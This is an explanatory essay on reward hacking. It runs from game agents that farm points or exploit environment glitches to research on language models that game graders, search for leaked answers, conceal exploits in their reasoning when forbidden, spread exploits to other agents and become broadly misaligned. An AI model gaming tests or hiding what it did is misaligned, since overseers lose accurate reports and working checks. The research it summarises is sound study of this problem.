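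DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, much like the bonus that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to go in circles. But a trainer who adds a shaping reward can usually remove it and still have a reward for the real task. Without the target points, the CoastRunners agent would have had little or no reward left, because its score included nothing for winning the race.

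### Enemies kept alive for their shields

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) turned the strategy game StarCraft II into 14 small battles for testing learning agents. A separate agent controls each soldier and sees only what is nearby, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

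The challenge offers a reward that matches this aim: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone as prohibitively hard in most of the battles. The default reward therefore counts damage and kills, and adds a bonus for victory.

Soldiers of one race, the Protoss, have shields that attackers must wear down before they can hurt the soldiers themselves. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the challenge, explains that these shields grow back if nobody hits the soldier for a while. Damage to shields counted towards the reward. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped finishing off Protoss enemies and instead repeatedly let their shields recover and shot them down again.

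A made-up example shows why this earns more points. Suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and agents earn 1 point for each point of damage and 10 for the kill. Killing the enemy earns 160 points. Shooting down its shield four times earns 200, and the agents can keep scoring because the enemy is still alive. A bonus for winning only means that agents must farm for more rounds to outscore a quick victory.

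The 2021 paper found the same behaviour in a battle between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The Stalkers' proper tactic is to shoot, run away and shoot again, so farming shields required only a small change in how they fought. After brief training, the agents won almost every time. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. This was the only one of the 14 battles that the paper's method did not master.

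The researchers could see the problem because they recorded wins separately from reward. In CoastRunners, OpenAI had assumed that one number could measure both.

Dharna and colleagues say the shield exploit was later patched but don't explain how. The exploit still appeared in the 2021 paper, two years after the challenge came out, so either the patch came later or it didn't cover this battle. Based on the theory of loops, one fix would be to deduct points whenever an enemy's shield grows back.

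### New screens and total levels in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, the player travels from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon, trains them to fight and challenges gym leaders. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* describes how Peter Whidden, a Seattle software engineer, trained an agent on the game over several years. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* adds that he ran 40 games at once, each sped up so that two hours of play took about six minutes. At that rate, 50,000 hours of play take less than three days.

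Whidden first wanted the agent to explore. His program kept small copies of screens the agent had already seen and compared the current screen with them at every step. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

The agent soon left the room where the game begins, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the animated water, flowers and walking people there kept producing combinations that the program counted as new. He told Dharna and colleagues that these rewards were "much easier to farm than continuing to the next town". He raised the amount by which a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

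A stricter threshold can also leave real progress unrewarded when places look alike. The agent later got lost in Mt. Moon, a cave full of similar passages, and never reached the second gym on the other side. The threshold may have contributed, but Whidden didn't test this separately. In October 2024, writing as PWhiddy in *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, he released a version that rewarded new map positions instead of new screens, so an agent standing beside a pond earns nothing from the moving water. This version reaches Cerulean, the city with the second gym, but Whidden made other changes at the same time, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

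A second failure came from a reward closer to XP. When the agent earned points only for new screens, it ran away from every fight. Whidden therefore added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in its party, the group a player carries around. The agent began to fight and to catch more Pokémon, as he intended.

Then the agent visited a Pokémon Center, where players can heal their Pokémon and use a computer to store some of them. It stored a few, which still belonged to the player but no longer counted towards the party's total, so the agent lost a large amount of reward at once. Afterwards it avoided Pokémon Centers altogether, and its party went unhealed until Whidden changed the reward again.

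His video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has a chapter called "PC Trauma", and GamesRadar also compares the agent's behavior to trauma. A less dramatic explanation is that training made the actions leading up to the loss less likely, including walking into the building. Taking the Pokémon out of storage would presumably have restored the points, but an agent that avoids the computer can't discover this. This faulty score caused the agent to avoid something useful, while most cause agents to do too much of something that doesn't help.

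The same reward also led the agent to make a bad purchase. A salesman near Mt. Moon charges a lot for a Magikarp, one of the weakest Pokémon in the game. The agent bought it more than 10,000 times during training because the purchase immediately added five levels to the party's total, and the reward counted those levels the same as a useful fighter's.

Other tricks did serve Whidden's purpose. He noticed that the agent always took the same odd path before meeting its first wild Pokémon, and this exact series of button presses guaranteed a catch with a single throw. People who try to finish games as fast as possible spend years learning to control random events this way. The agent really did catch the Pokémon, but the path would be useless in a game that started differently.

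*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its agents also exploited particular parts of the reward, so Whidden's rewards were not unusually careless.

### When an agent can fake the right result

In the cases so far, the agents actually did what earned points. The boat hit its targets, and the Stalkers damaged the shields. The fault was in the score, which rewarded the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this from a fault in the environment, where the score rewards a sensible result but a bug or a gap in the rules lets the agent get credit without doing the intended work.

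The StarCraft challenge had both faults. Jakob Foerster, one of its creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without points for damage. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. But when they watched the battles, they saw the soldiers run out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought well enough to win. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

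In Minecraft, a more complicated example, players dig up materials to make tools that can dig up better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), researchers wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. An agent that started with random actions earned almost no reward, so the researchers first trained a model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online videos and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

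They gave points for each item a player needs on the way. These are some of them:

| Item | Number rewarded | Points each | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | no limit |

The limits kept the agent from farming wood forever. All the limited items, including those not shown here, were worth 24 points in total. The researchers left diamonds and diamond pickaxes unlimited so that the agent would keep making progress after its first success.

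The researchers also knew that these rewards could mislead an agent. The fastest way to collect stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the player needs to make a stone pickaxe.

Dharna and colleagues describe a trap that was harder to foresee. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it or used any materials. The player can't use the item, and the game doesn't record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect points for phantom crafting tables, which left it without a real table for making a wooden pickaxe.

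Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners earned more points than racing. The phantom table was a poor choice even for earning points, since it gave 1 point and blocked the way to most of the other 23. But that point came quickly, while the larger rewards required a long series of actions that the agent seldom completed. The researchers also used a discount factor of 0.999 per action, so at 20 actions a second, a reward 50 seconds away counted for only about 37% of its full value.

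The researchers started the successful agent's reinforcement learning from a model they had trained further on videos of the first few minutes of new games, in which people regularly make crafting tables properly. They didn't see phantom crafting in this agent. They think it was less likely to get stuck using the shortcut because it already knew the proper method, and that once it could reach the later items, the shortcut was no longer worthwhile. Both explanations could hold with the glitch still in the game.

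| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent with extra training | Skilled human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The two accounts of the unsuccessful agent differ. According to Dharna and colleagues, it failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe, and the researchers thought phantom crafting was the main reason. According to the 2022 paper, it got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, which it could hardly have done without a working pickaxe. The paper's explanation for why it got no further is that the original model was unlikely ever to smelt iron. The accounts may describe different training runs. The glitch is plausible, but its effect on the published result is uncertain.

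### Why the same score can work on another course

Whether a failure is classed as a faulty score or a faulty environment depends partly on how it is repaired. If the Minecraft reward had counted the game's own crafting records, a phantom table would have earned nothing, even with the glitch. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed the StarCraft soldiers' escape as a faulty reward if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty. In another of their cases, agents played hide-and-seek on a field without edges, and the hiders won by running away forever behind a wall they carried. The researchers fenced the field and added a penalty for leaving it.

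A reward function assigns numbers to events, but the environment determines how often an agent can make those events happen and what it must give up to do so. Suppose that a boat race has 30 targets worth 10 points each, that finishing takes 60 seconds, and that the game always stops after 60 seconds. Racing earns 300 points. If the course also has a lagoon where three more targets reappear every 5 seconds, circling there for a minute earns 12 × 30 = 360 points, 20% more than racing. If those targets take 10 seconds to reappear, circling earns only 180 points, and the agent should race.

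Both courses use the same scoring rule, "10 points for each target", so a designer who read only the rule could not tell which course would produce a boat that races. The best strategy also depends on the time limit. With two minutes available and targets that return every 10 seconds, the boat scores the most, 480 points, by circling for one minute and racing for the other, which means it finishes the race a minute later than it could have.

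Dharna and colleagues think the real CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked the lagoon or if its targets had been in slightly different places. They didn't rerun the experiment, but Whidden's Pokémon agent offers some evidence that the environment can affect whether an agent exploits a reward. His reward for new screens helped the agent find its way out of the first room, but outdoors the same reward, with the same threshold, kept it beside the flowers.

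## What went wrong with the score in NetHack, and did a new measure fix it?

OpenAI found the fault in CoastRunners' score by watching the boat, but researchers knew in advance that the score in the dungeon game NetHack was flawed. They published a warning about it in 2020 and used the score in a competition in 2021. In 2024, some of the same people helped to replace it.

NetHack, first released in 1987, gives the player one hero and a dungeon of more than 50 levels. The hero has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, escape the dungeon, get through five extremely hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this *ascension*. The program builds a different dungeon for each game, and death is permanent.

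In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) connected the game to learning agents. The researchers would consider it solved once an agent ascended ten times in a row with randomly chosen characters. The longest recorded human streak for that version of the game was 61.

A reward for ascension alone would match this aim exactly and be easy for a program to check, but Dharna and colleagues point out that ascension is too rare to learn from. If every game earns 0, a hero who walks into a wall until he starves gets the same reward as one who fights his way down ten levels, so training doesn't push the policy towards the second. Even if an untrained agent won one game in a million, and each game took 10,000 steps, it would need about 10 billion steps on average to get its first reward. That is ten times as many as Küttler and colleagues used to train their agents.

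Küttler and colleagues therefore recommended comparing agents by the game's own score for now. The score rises with the depth the hero reaches, the monsters he kills, the gold he collects and what he learns about potions, scrolls and wands, all of which usually go with good play. But they warned that expert players can win while minimising their score, and that training agents to maximise it would probably not be enough to solve the game.

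### The 2021 competition

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that drew 631 submissions. Teams could train an agent or write a program by hand. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry ascended, so median score decided the ranking.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning entry, median game | 5,300 |
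| Minimum needed to ascend | 12,200 |
| Average human game that ended in ascension | 6.98 million |

The winning entry's median score was less than half the minimum for an ascension and only just above what players consider a beginner's score. But when it played a Valkyrie, one of the strongest characters, about one game in 20 scored more than 30,000, over twice the minimum for an ascension. These games were still far from won, so a losing game can outscore a winning one.

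Using the median created a second problem. The organisers made every entry play all the character types, and weak characters such as the Tourist and the Healer tended to score badly. Raising scores that were already above an entry's median did not change the median, so a team could move up only by improving its poor games.

Ranking programs by median score favours caution. Suppose one program scores 1,000 in every game, while a bolder one scores 300 in six games out of ten and 10,000 in the other four. The bolder program has the higher mean, 4,180 against 1,000, but it would lose because its median is only 300.

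Some entries kept their heroes on the top level of the dungeon, where weak characters were safer. These heroes reached other levels only by accident, for example by falling through a hole. Other entries quit a game once its score had passed a certain value. Each finalist had to play 4,096 games in a day, so quitting a game that had already scored well enough left more time for the others.

A hero who doesn't explore can easily run out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think that staying on the top levels probably contributed to the many deaths from hunger. For the winning program, AutoAscend, 32% of games ended while the hero had fainted from lack of food. AutoAscend's rules were to eat fresh corpses first, then stored rations, and to pray for help only when the hero was already fainting. Some of the fainting was therefore a side effect of these rules, so the 32% figure isn't proof of camping.

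### Who gamed the score?

According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in the competition "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly. The word "learned" is misleading for most of the leading entries, because it suggests that they discovered the tactic by trial and error. The top three programs used no neural network and followed strategies their programmers had written by hand.

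Even the best entry in the neural category, RAPH, was a hybrid. A network trained by reinforcement learning took over when a monster was near, but hand-written rules controlled exploration and chose which skill to use. RAPH appears to have kept its heroes on the first level, a choice that must therefore have come mainly from the rules. The third-place entry in that category also stayed on the first level, but it may have learned to do so through training.

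Hambro and colleagues call the restriction "intentional" and say that many teams pursued score at the expense of progress. People who had read the ranking rule therefore did much of the gaming. They were like the Star Wars Galaxies players who learned every profession in alphabetical order, except that nobody had tried to hide the rule from the teams.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the score alone, and it behaved quite differently. It hurried down the stairs, collecting points for reaching new levels and for the gold it found there, without first becoming strong enough to survive. It also killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, which earned points and stopped the pet from killing monsters that the agent might have scored from.

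Reinforcement learning pushes up the average score, so this agent gained nothing by protecting its median. With the same game score, agents camped in a contest ranked by median and dived recklessly in ordinary training. The two cases differ in other ways too, but they show that the score alone doesn't determine which bad strategy will succeed.

### A human player's chance of winning

Hambro and colleagues suggested that a future contest might rank agents by the achievements they reach along the way. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) chose another method for *BALROG*, a collection of game-based tests for language models. They took a large set of games played by people and recorded the dungeon and experience levels each player reached, and whether the player ascended. Experience levels work much as they do in D&D, so they roughly measure the hero's strength.

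For each dungeon level, the researchers calculated how often people who had got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level. If an agent reaches dungeon level d and experience level x, its progress is the higher of the two results:

progress = max[P(win | d), P(win | x)].

The starting levels count as 0% and ascension as 100%. An expert who wins with 12,200 points scores 100%, while a Valkyrie who dies with 30,000 is scored only on the dungeon and experience levels she reached. Gold no longer counts. In the first results, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 1.57%, and the best single game by any model ended at dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

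The new measure is right for a finished game, but it scores an unfinished one as if the agent were in roughly the same position as the people who reached the same level. People who get deep into the dungeon have usually prepared for it. An agent may not have, and it can still score well because the measure takes the higher figure.

Suppose that 10% of the people who reached dungeon level 10 went on to win, and 12% of those who reached experience level 10. (These figures are invented.)

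| Hero | Dungeon level | Experience level | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 12% | 10% |
| Diver | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Camper | 1 | 10 | 12% | 0% |

The diver gets nearly as much credit as the balanced hero, even if he dies on arrival. The camper gets exactly as much, though he would have to find enough food and monsters on the first level. Taking the lower figure would remove both shortcuts, but would give no credit to a hero who had trained well and was about to go down.

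### Has anyone inflated the new measure?

The agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score alone did dive. On BALROG's scale, a hero like that would get full credit for the deepest level he reached, however weak he was when he got there. But the agent predates that scale by a year, so it isn't evidence that anyone has dived to inflate a progress figure.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that keep notes and tools from one game to the next. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over the experiment. But the researchers measured improvement in NetHack by the game's score, so their results can't show whether a model would rush down through the dungeon to raise its BALROG figure.

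The highest progress figures here raise a different doubt. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a searchable log of everything that had happened in their games. The best single run reached 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. When an agent played five games in succession and kept its log between games, the best game reached 40.8%.

All five games took place in the same dungeon. A person whose hero dies normally starts again in a new one, so the human figures don't account for a player who may already know where the stairs are. A result of 40.8% therefore doesn't mean the agent had a two-in-five chance of winning. Researchers could test the measure by counting how often agents that reach a given figure go on to win. If agents win much less often than people do from the same point, the measure overstates their progress.

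None of this shows that a team has deliberately gamed BALROG's measure, perhaps partly because researchers have mostly used it to report results while training agents on something else.

### Reporting progress, training on score

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, September 2026) reports BALROG's measure because, as the paper notes, the game's score doesn't always go with winning. But its reinforcement learning still uses the change in that score as the reward, and an agent can farm score in one place just like ordinary XP.

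They don't explain the choice, but one practical reason is obvious. BALROG's figure can rise only when the hero reaches a new dungeon level or experience level. The score also rises with smaller successes, such as killing a monster or picking up gold, so an agent gets feedback much more often.

The study compared agents that chose individual game commands with agents that could call ready-made *skills*, small programs for jobs such as exploring or fighting. These are average results for one small language model, Qwen-3.5-4B:

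| Agent | Score | Progress | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, before training | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Commands, after training | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Skills, before training | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Skills, after training | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |
| Skills, after imitation and training | 1,016 | 5.25% | 5.86 |

Training on the score raised all three measures for both kinds of agent, so the score was still a useful target at this early stage of the game. The agents were far from the point where an expert might win with a low score, and a hero who can't yet survive on level 2 gains from almost anything that earns points.

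However, the measures did not rise together. After training, the agent that used individual commands scored higher on BALROG's progress measure than the untrained agent with skills, although it went almost a whole level less deep on average. Most of its progress probably came from experience levels, since it had barely left the top of the dungeon. A camper gains progress in the same way, though this agent did so at a very low level. This is hardly cheating, because a beginner does need to get stronger before going down.

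In the last row, the model first learned to imitate games played by a larger model. Compared with training alone, this raised its final score by about half, but its progress by only 20% and its depth by 6%. The three scales aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't prove that the extra points were worthless. But Cupiał and colleagues were right to report more than the score, because someone who saw only the score would have thought imitation took the agent much further into the dungeon than it did.

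BALROG's measure fixed part of the problem by ranking a win above any loss, which the score could not do. It has not replaced the score as a training reward here, and nobody knows how well it would resist gaming if agents trained on it directly.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Ascension is rare, so another option is to train agents on a smaller task with a clear finish. One such task in the NetHack environment is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent gets 50 points for standing next to her and nothing for getting close. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human games.

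Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of the short messages NetHack displays, such as "The door opens", and asked it which was the better sign for a player. They used its answers to train a reward function that scored each message the agent encountered.

To keep the agent from farming a single message, the researchers divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times that message had appeared in that game. A second appearance was worth an eighth of the first and a third was worth one twenty-seventh, so endless repetition could add only about 20% to the first reward. Without this rule, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use objects it had no means of using.

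On the ordinary game, an agent trained only on the messages scored higher than one trained on the score itself. On the Oracle task, the combined rewards led to success about 30% of the time according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to a later account by Dharna and colleagues. The researchers watched the games and saw that the agent almost never went past the first level.

The agent had found another way to finish the task. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While the hero hallucinated, other monsters looked like random creatures from the game. The agent approached a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the hero lived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The environment checked only what the neighbouring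 character looked like, so it marked the task complete.

The phantom crafting table in Minecraft relied on a similar gap between what the program checked and what had happened. That shortcut took a few clicks, whereas this one required the agent to survive a long time, defeat the right monster and then hold back from fighting. The agent trained on the Oracle reward alone never found it. The reward for promising messages taught the agent skills that it could then use to exploit the reward for finding the Oracle, which Klissarov and colleagues call "misalignment by composition".

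Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers should never assume an environment is free of such exploits just because earlier agents haven't found any. The Oracle task had been public since 2020, but weaker agents had not exposed its faulty check, probably because they seldom survived long enough or behaved in the unusual way needed to trigger it. If weak agents find no exploits, that is therefore poor evidence about what a stronger agent will do.

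Stronger search doesn't always lead to the exploit. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the resulting reward led the agent down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. They also tried a stricter version of the task, in which success counted only if the hero was not hallucinating. Agents trained with the combined rewards could still solve it, but less often.

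## Do language models game a grader more once they know how it works?

The NetHack agent could exploit the Oracle task only after it had learned to survive long enough to meet the right monster. A language model may not need to find such a flaw by chance, because its training text can include manuals for the software that will test its work and articles about reward hacking.

To train a language model against a grader, developers give the model a problem, such as a program to write, and have it produce a group of attempts. The grader scores each attempt, often by running tests. In a simple version of the method, a training algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose one attempt in eight passes and earns 1 point, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.125, so the passing attempt is 0.875 above average and each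 of the others is 0.125 below. These numbers are the same whether the passing attempt solved the problem or got past a faulty test.

Training can strengthen a shortcut only after the model has tried it. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the shortcut, a group of 32 attempts will include it about 0.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% if the chance is 1 in 100. A model may first try a shortcut by accident, because earlier training taught it about the grader's flaw, or because it has seen another agent's work.

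### Finding a flaw by trial and error

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied how models find shortcuts in simple games. They planted the game's solution and a buggy copy of its code among the files each model could access. Software recorded when a model opened the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether it had cheated.

Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle (a sliding-tile game) at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the games got harder. Each model played each game only ten times at each level, so the general trend is more reliable than any single cheating rate.

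Three of the models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a full record of the earlier games. They often played several games before they first opened the solution, and after that they almost always opened it again. The models weren't trained between games, so what they learned came from the record.

Models can also have such habits before they start a task. In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave coding models difficult problems from three large open-source projects, on a machine with no network access and no copy of the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answers. The models typically tried to solve a problem honestly first and began searching when they got stuck. They looked for a later version of the project that contained the solution, first in the project's own records and then elsewhere on the machine. They rarely did this on easy problems.

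Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that had leaked them. This is an inference, since he did not have access to that training. It would explain why different models used similar commands to look for something that wasn't there. If he is right, a flaw in one grader can affect how a model behaves under another grader without that flaw.

### Knowing about a flaw from earlier training

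MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models documents about flaws in their training environments, then trained the models in those environments (*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, 2025). The models learned to exploit the flaws.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of knowing how a grader works from the effect of being trained with it. They first gave four small open models almost 47,000 invented documents about a flawed grader and its weaknesses. They then trained the models on hard programming problems, using that grader to determine the reward. A stricter grader without those flaws checked which solutions were genuine, but its results didn't affect the reward. All four models learned to exploit the flawed grader.

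The researchers then tested the documents and the training separately on two of the models. With only one or the other, the models rarely passed the flawed grader, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Without the documents, a model hardly ever tried the exploit, so training had little to reinforce, and a model that had only read about the exploit received no reward for using it.

The documents that taught the models about these exploits also described them as misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers want. Training still pushed the models towards using them.

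A model may also exploit a grader in ways that its training has not rewarded. Some graders are *reward models*, which developers train to predict the answers people will prefer, but which can favour irrelevant features of an answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model what reward models favour. The model went on to exploit preferences that its later training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which trial and error alone would not explain.

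### Does permission make things worse?

According to a summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained learned to game tests, and they also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their developers' aims. When the instructions during training said that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop this wider misbehaviour. Researchers call giving such instructions *inoculation prompting*.

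One explanation is that models learn from text that links cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. Rewarding a model for forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen those other behaviours too, while rewarding it for something it is allowed to do need not have that effect.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, including how often the model framed a colleague for breaking the law in order to expand its own role. Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

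The researchers then tried permitting reward hacking in advance. Before training against the grader, the model read about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against the practice. But it learned to hack sooner than in runs without the documents, and its misalignment scores after learning to hack were higher than in any of those runs, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55.

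Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Each kind had only four or five runs, but a separation this clean would rarely arise by chance. The result comes from one model in one environment, though, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

Other attempts to repeat the original finding have given less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that a prompt asking the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment. When a reader pointed out that most of the rates were low and the uncertainty large, one of the researchers agreed that it was hard to conclude much. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that its models hacked consistently but became misaligned in other ways only some of the time.

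Hu and colleagues compared permission with prohibition more directly. They described the flaws in the model's instructions and added one of several comments, from a request to exploit them to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. The models learned to exploit the grader under every version. Prohibitions delayed this and made it somewhat less common. They had a much larger effect on how some models described what they were doing. The table gives the share of exploits that a model openly described in its written reasoning:

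| Model | Asked to hack | Told hacking is okay | No comment | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 97.7% | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.6% |

In the other cases, the reasoning left the exploit out or presented it as legitimate. When the researchers asked the smaller Qwen model about the exploits in general, it still classed them as reward hacking, but when they asked about its own use of them, its answers often described them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Someone who read only the reasoning of either Qwen model would therefore have caught nearly every exploit when the model had permission to hack, and almost none when its instructions forbade it. But Gemma still described most of its exploits openly when told not to hack.

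### Learning an exploit from another agent

Coding agents now often work in teams and build on each other's code. To find out whether exploits spread this way, Hu and colleagues used two of their trained models as sources. Each source passed on 3, 5 or 10 of its solutions to a second agent, which had a different problem to solve and had not gone through the same training. The second agent learned only that these solutions had passed the grader. These are the shares of its own solutions that used an exploit, with the larger Qwen model as the source:

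| Second agent | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Sources that had only gone through the training passed on no exploits, and those that had only read the documents led to exploits in at most 2.1% of solutions. These low rates are not very surprising, because those sources had hardly any exploits to pass on. The comparison shows what it takes to produce a source of exploits, and the table shows how easily other agents learn from one.

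Adoption also depended on the kind of exploit. The Qwen model's exploit looked like an ordinary supporting file for the tests. Gemma, the other source, used one that looked out of place in a solution, and Claude Opus 4.7 adopted it less than 20% of the time.

Star Wars Galaxies players had to pool their hints to work out a rule. The second agents were more like Battlefield 6 players who used a join code from Reddit to enter an XP farm, because someone else had already done the work. But a player who posts a join code knows that it leads to a farm and that readers are looking for one. The source agents just handed over their program code, and the second agents had asked only for help with programming.

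A weak model may fail to copy an exploit that it would otherwise use, so low adoption doesn't always mean that a model is trustworthy. Weakness is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low rate, since it is a strong programmer. But its rate was higher in another test, where agents that failed could see the error messages and try again for up to eight rounds. Among the problems that GPT-5.5 failed at first, it went on to use an exploit in 14.5% with 3 examples and 24.9% with 10.

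Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit will keep spreading after its original source is gone. Suppose each agent gives its successful solutions to the next. Let x be the share of these solutions that use an exploit, and k the number of solutions the next agent sees. Let θ₁ (theta) be the chance that this agent uses an exploit after seeing exactly one, and u₀ its chance of passing after seeing none.

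When x is small, the chance of seeing one exploit is about kx, so the chance of using one is about kxθ₁. The agent passes honestly with a probability of about u₀. The share of exploits among its own successful solutions is therefore about

x × kθ₁ / u₀.

Exploits spread if kθ₁/u₀ is greater than 1 and die out if it is less, where k is the number of solutions an agent sees, θ₁ is its chance of copying a single exploit, and u₀ is the share of problems it can solve honestly. Suppose an agent sees 5 solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a single exploit. If it can solve 80% of the problems honestly, the ratio is 0.625, and a 2% share of exploits falls to 1.25% at the next agent. If it can solve only 30%, the ratio is about 1.67, and the share rises to 3.3% at the next agent and 5.6% at the one after.

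In the experiments, honest solutions tended to crowd out exploits across the full set of problems, but on hard problems exploits survived in several chains of six agents. Exploits became more common in the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that started from Gemma's exploit. The agents also added code comments justifying the exploit, and these became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. Farms in games have spread under similar conditions, with players of Destiny and Battlefield 6 flocking to them when the intended route gave poor rewards.

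### Knowing what the grader will accept

An example of another agent getting past a test can show an agent both how to do it and that the grader accepted it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to separate these two kinds of knowledge with 17 experiments, most of them on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to work around the test but allowed them to report the problem.

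Giving agents that worked alone a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number that cheated from 4 out of 60 to 12 out of 60. Adding that the system had accepted the cheat from a teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, agents had no cheat to copy, but 30 out of 68 cheated when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 out of 68 when not told this. Knowing what would count as success therefore seems to have mattered more than knowing a way to cheat, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of problems.

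The two kinds of knowledge together had a very large effect in teams. Among agents that saw a shared record of the system accepting a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

The effect could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, so the effect seems to have depended mostly on the conversation.

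Honest agents could spread information too. In one test, a single cheater's unlabelled work led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

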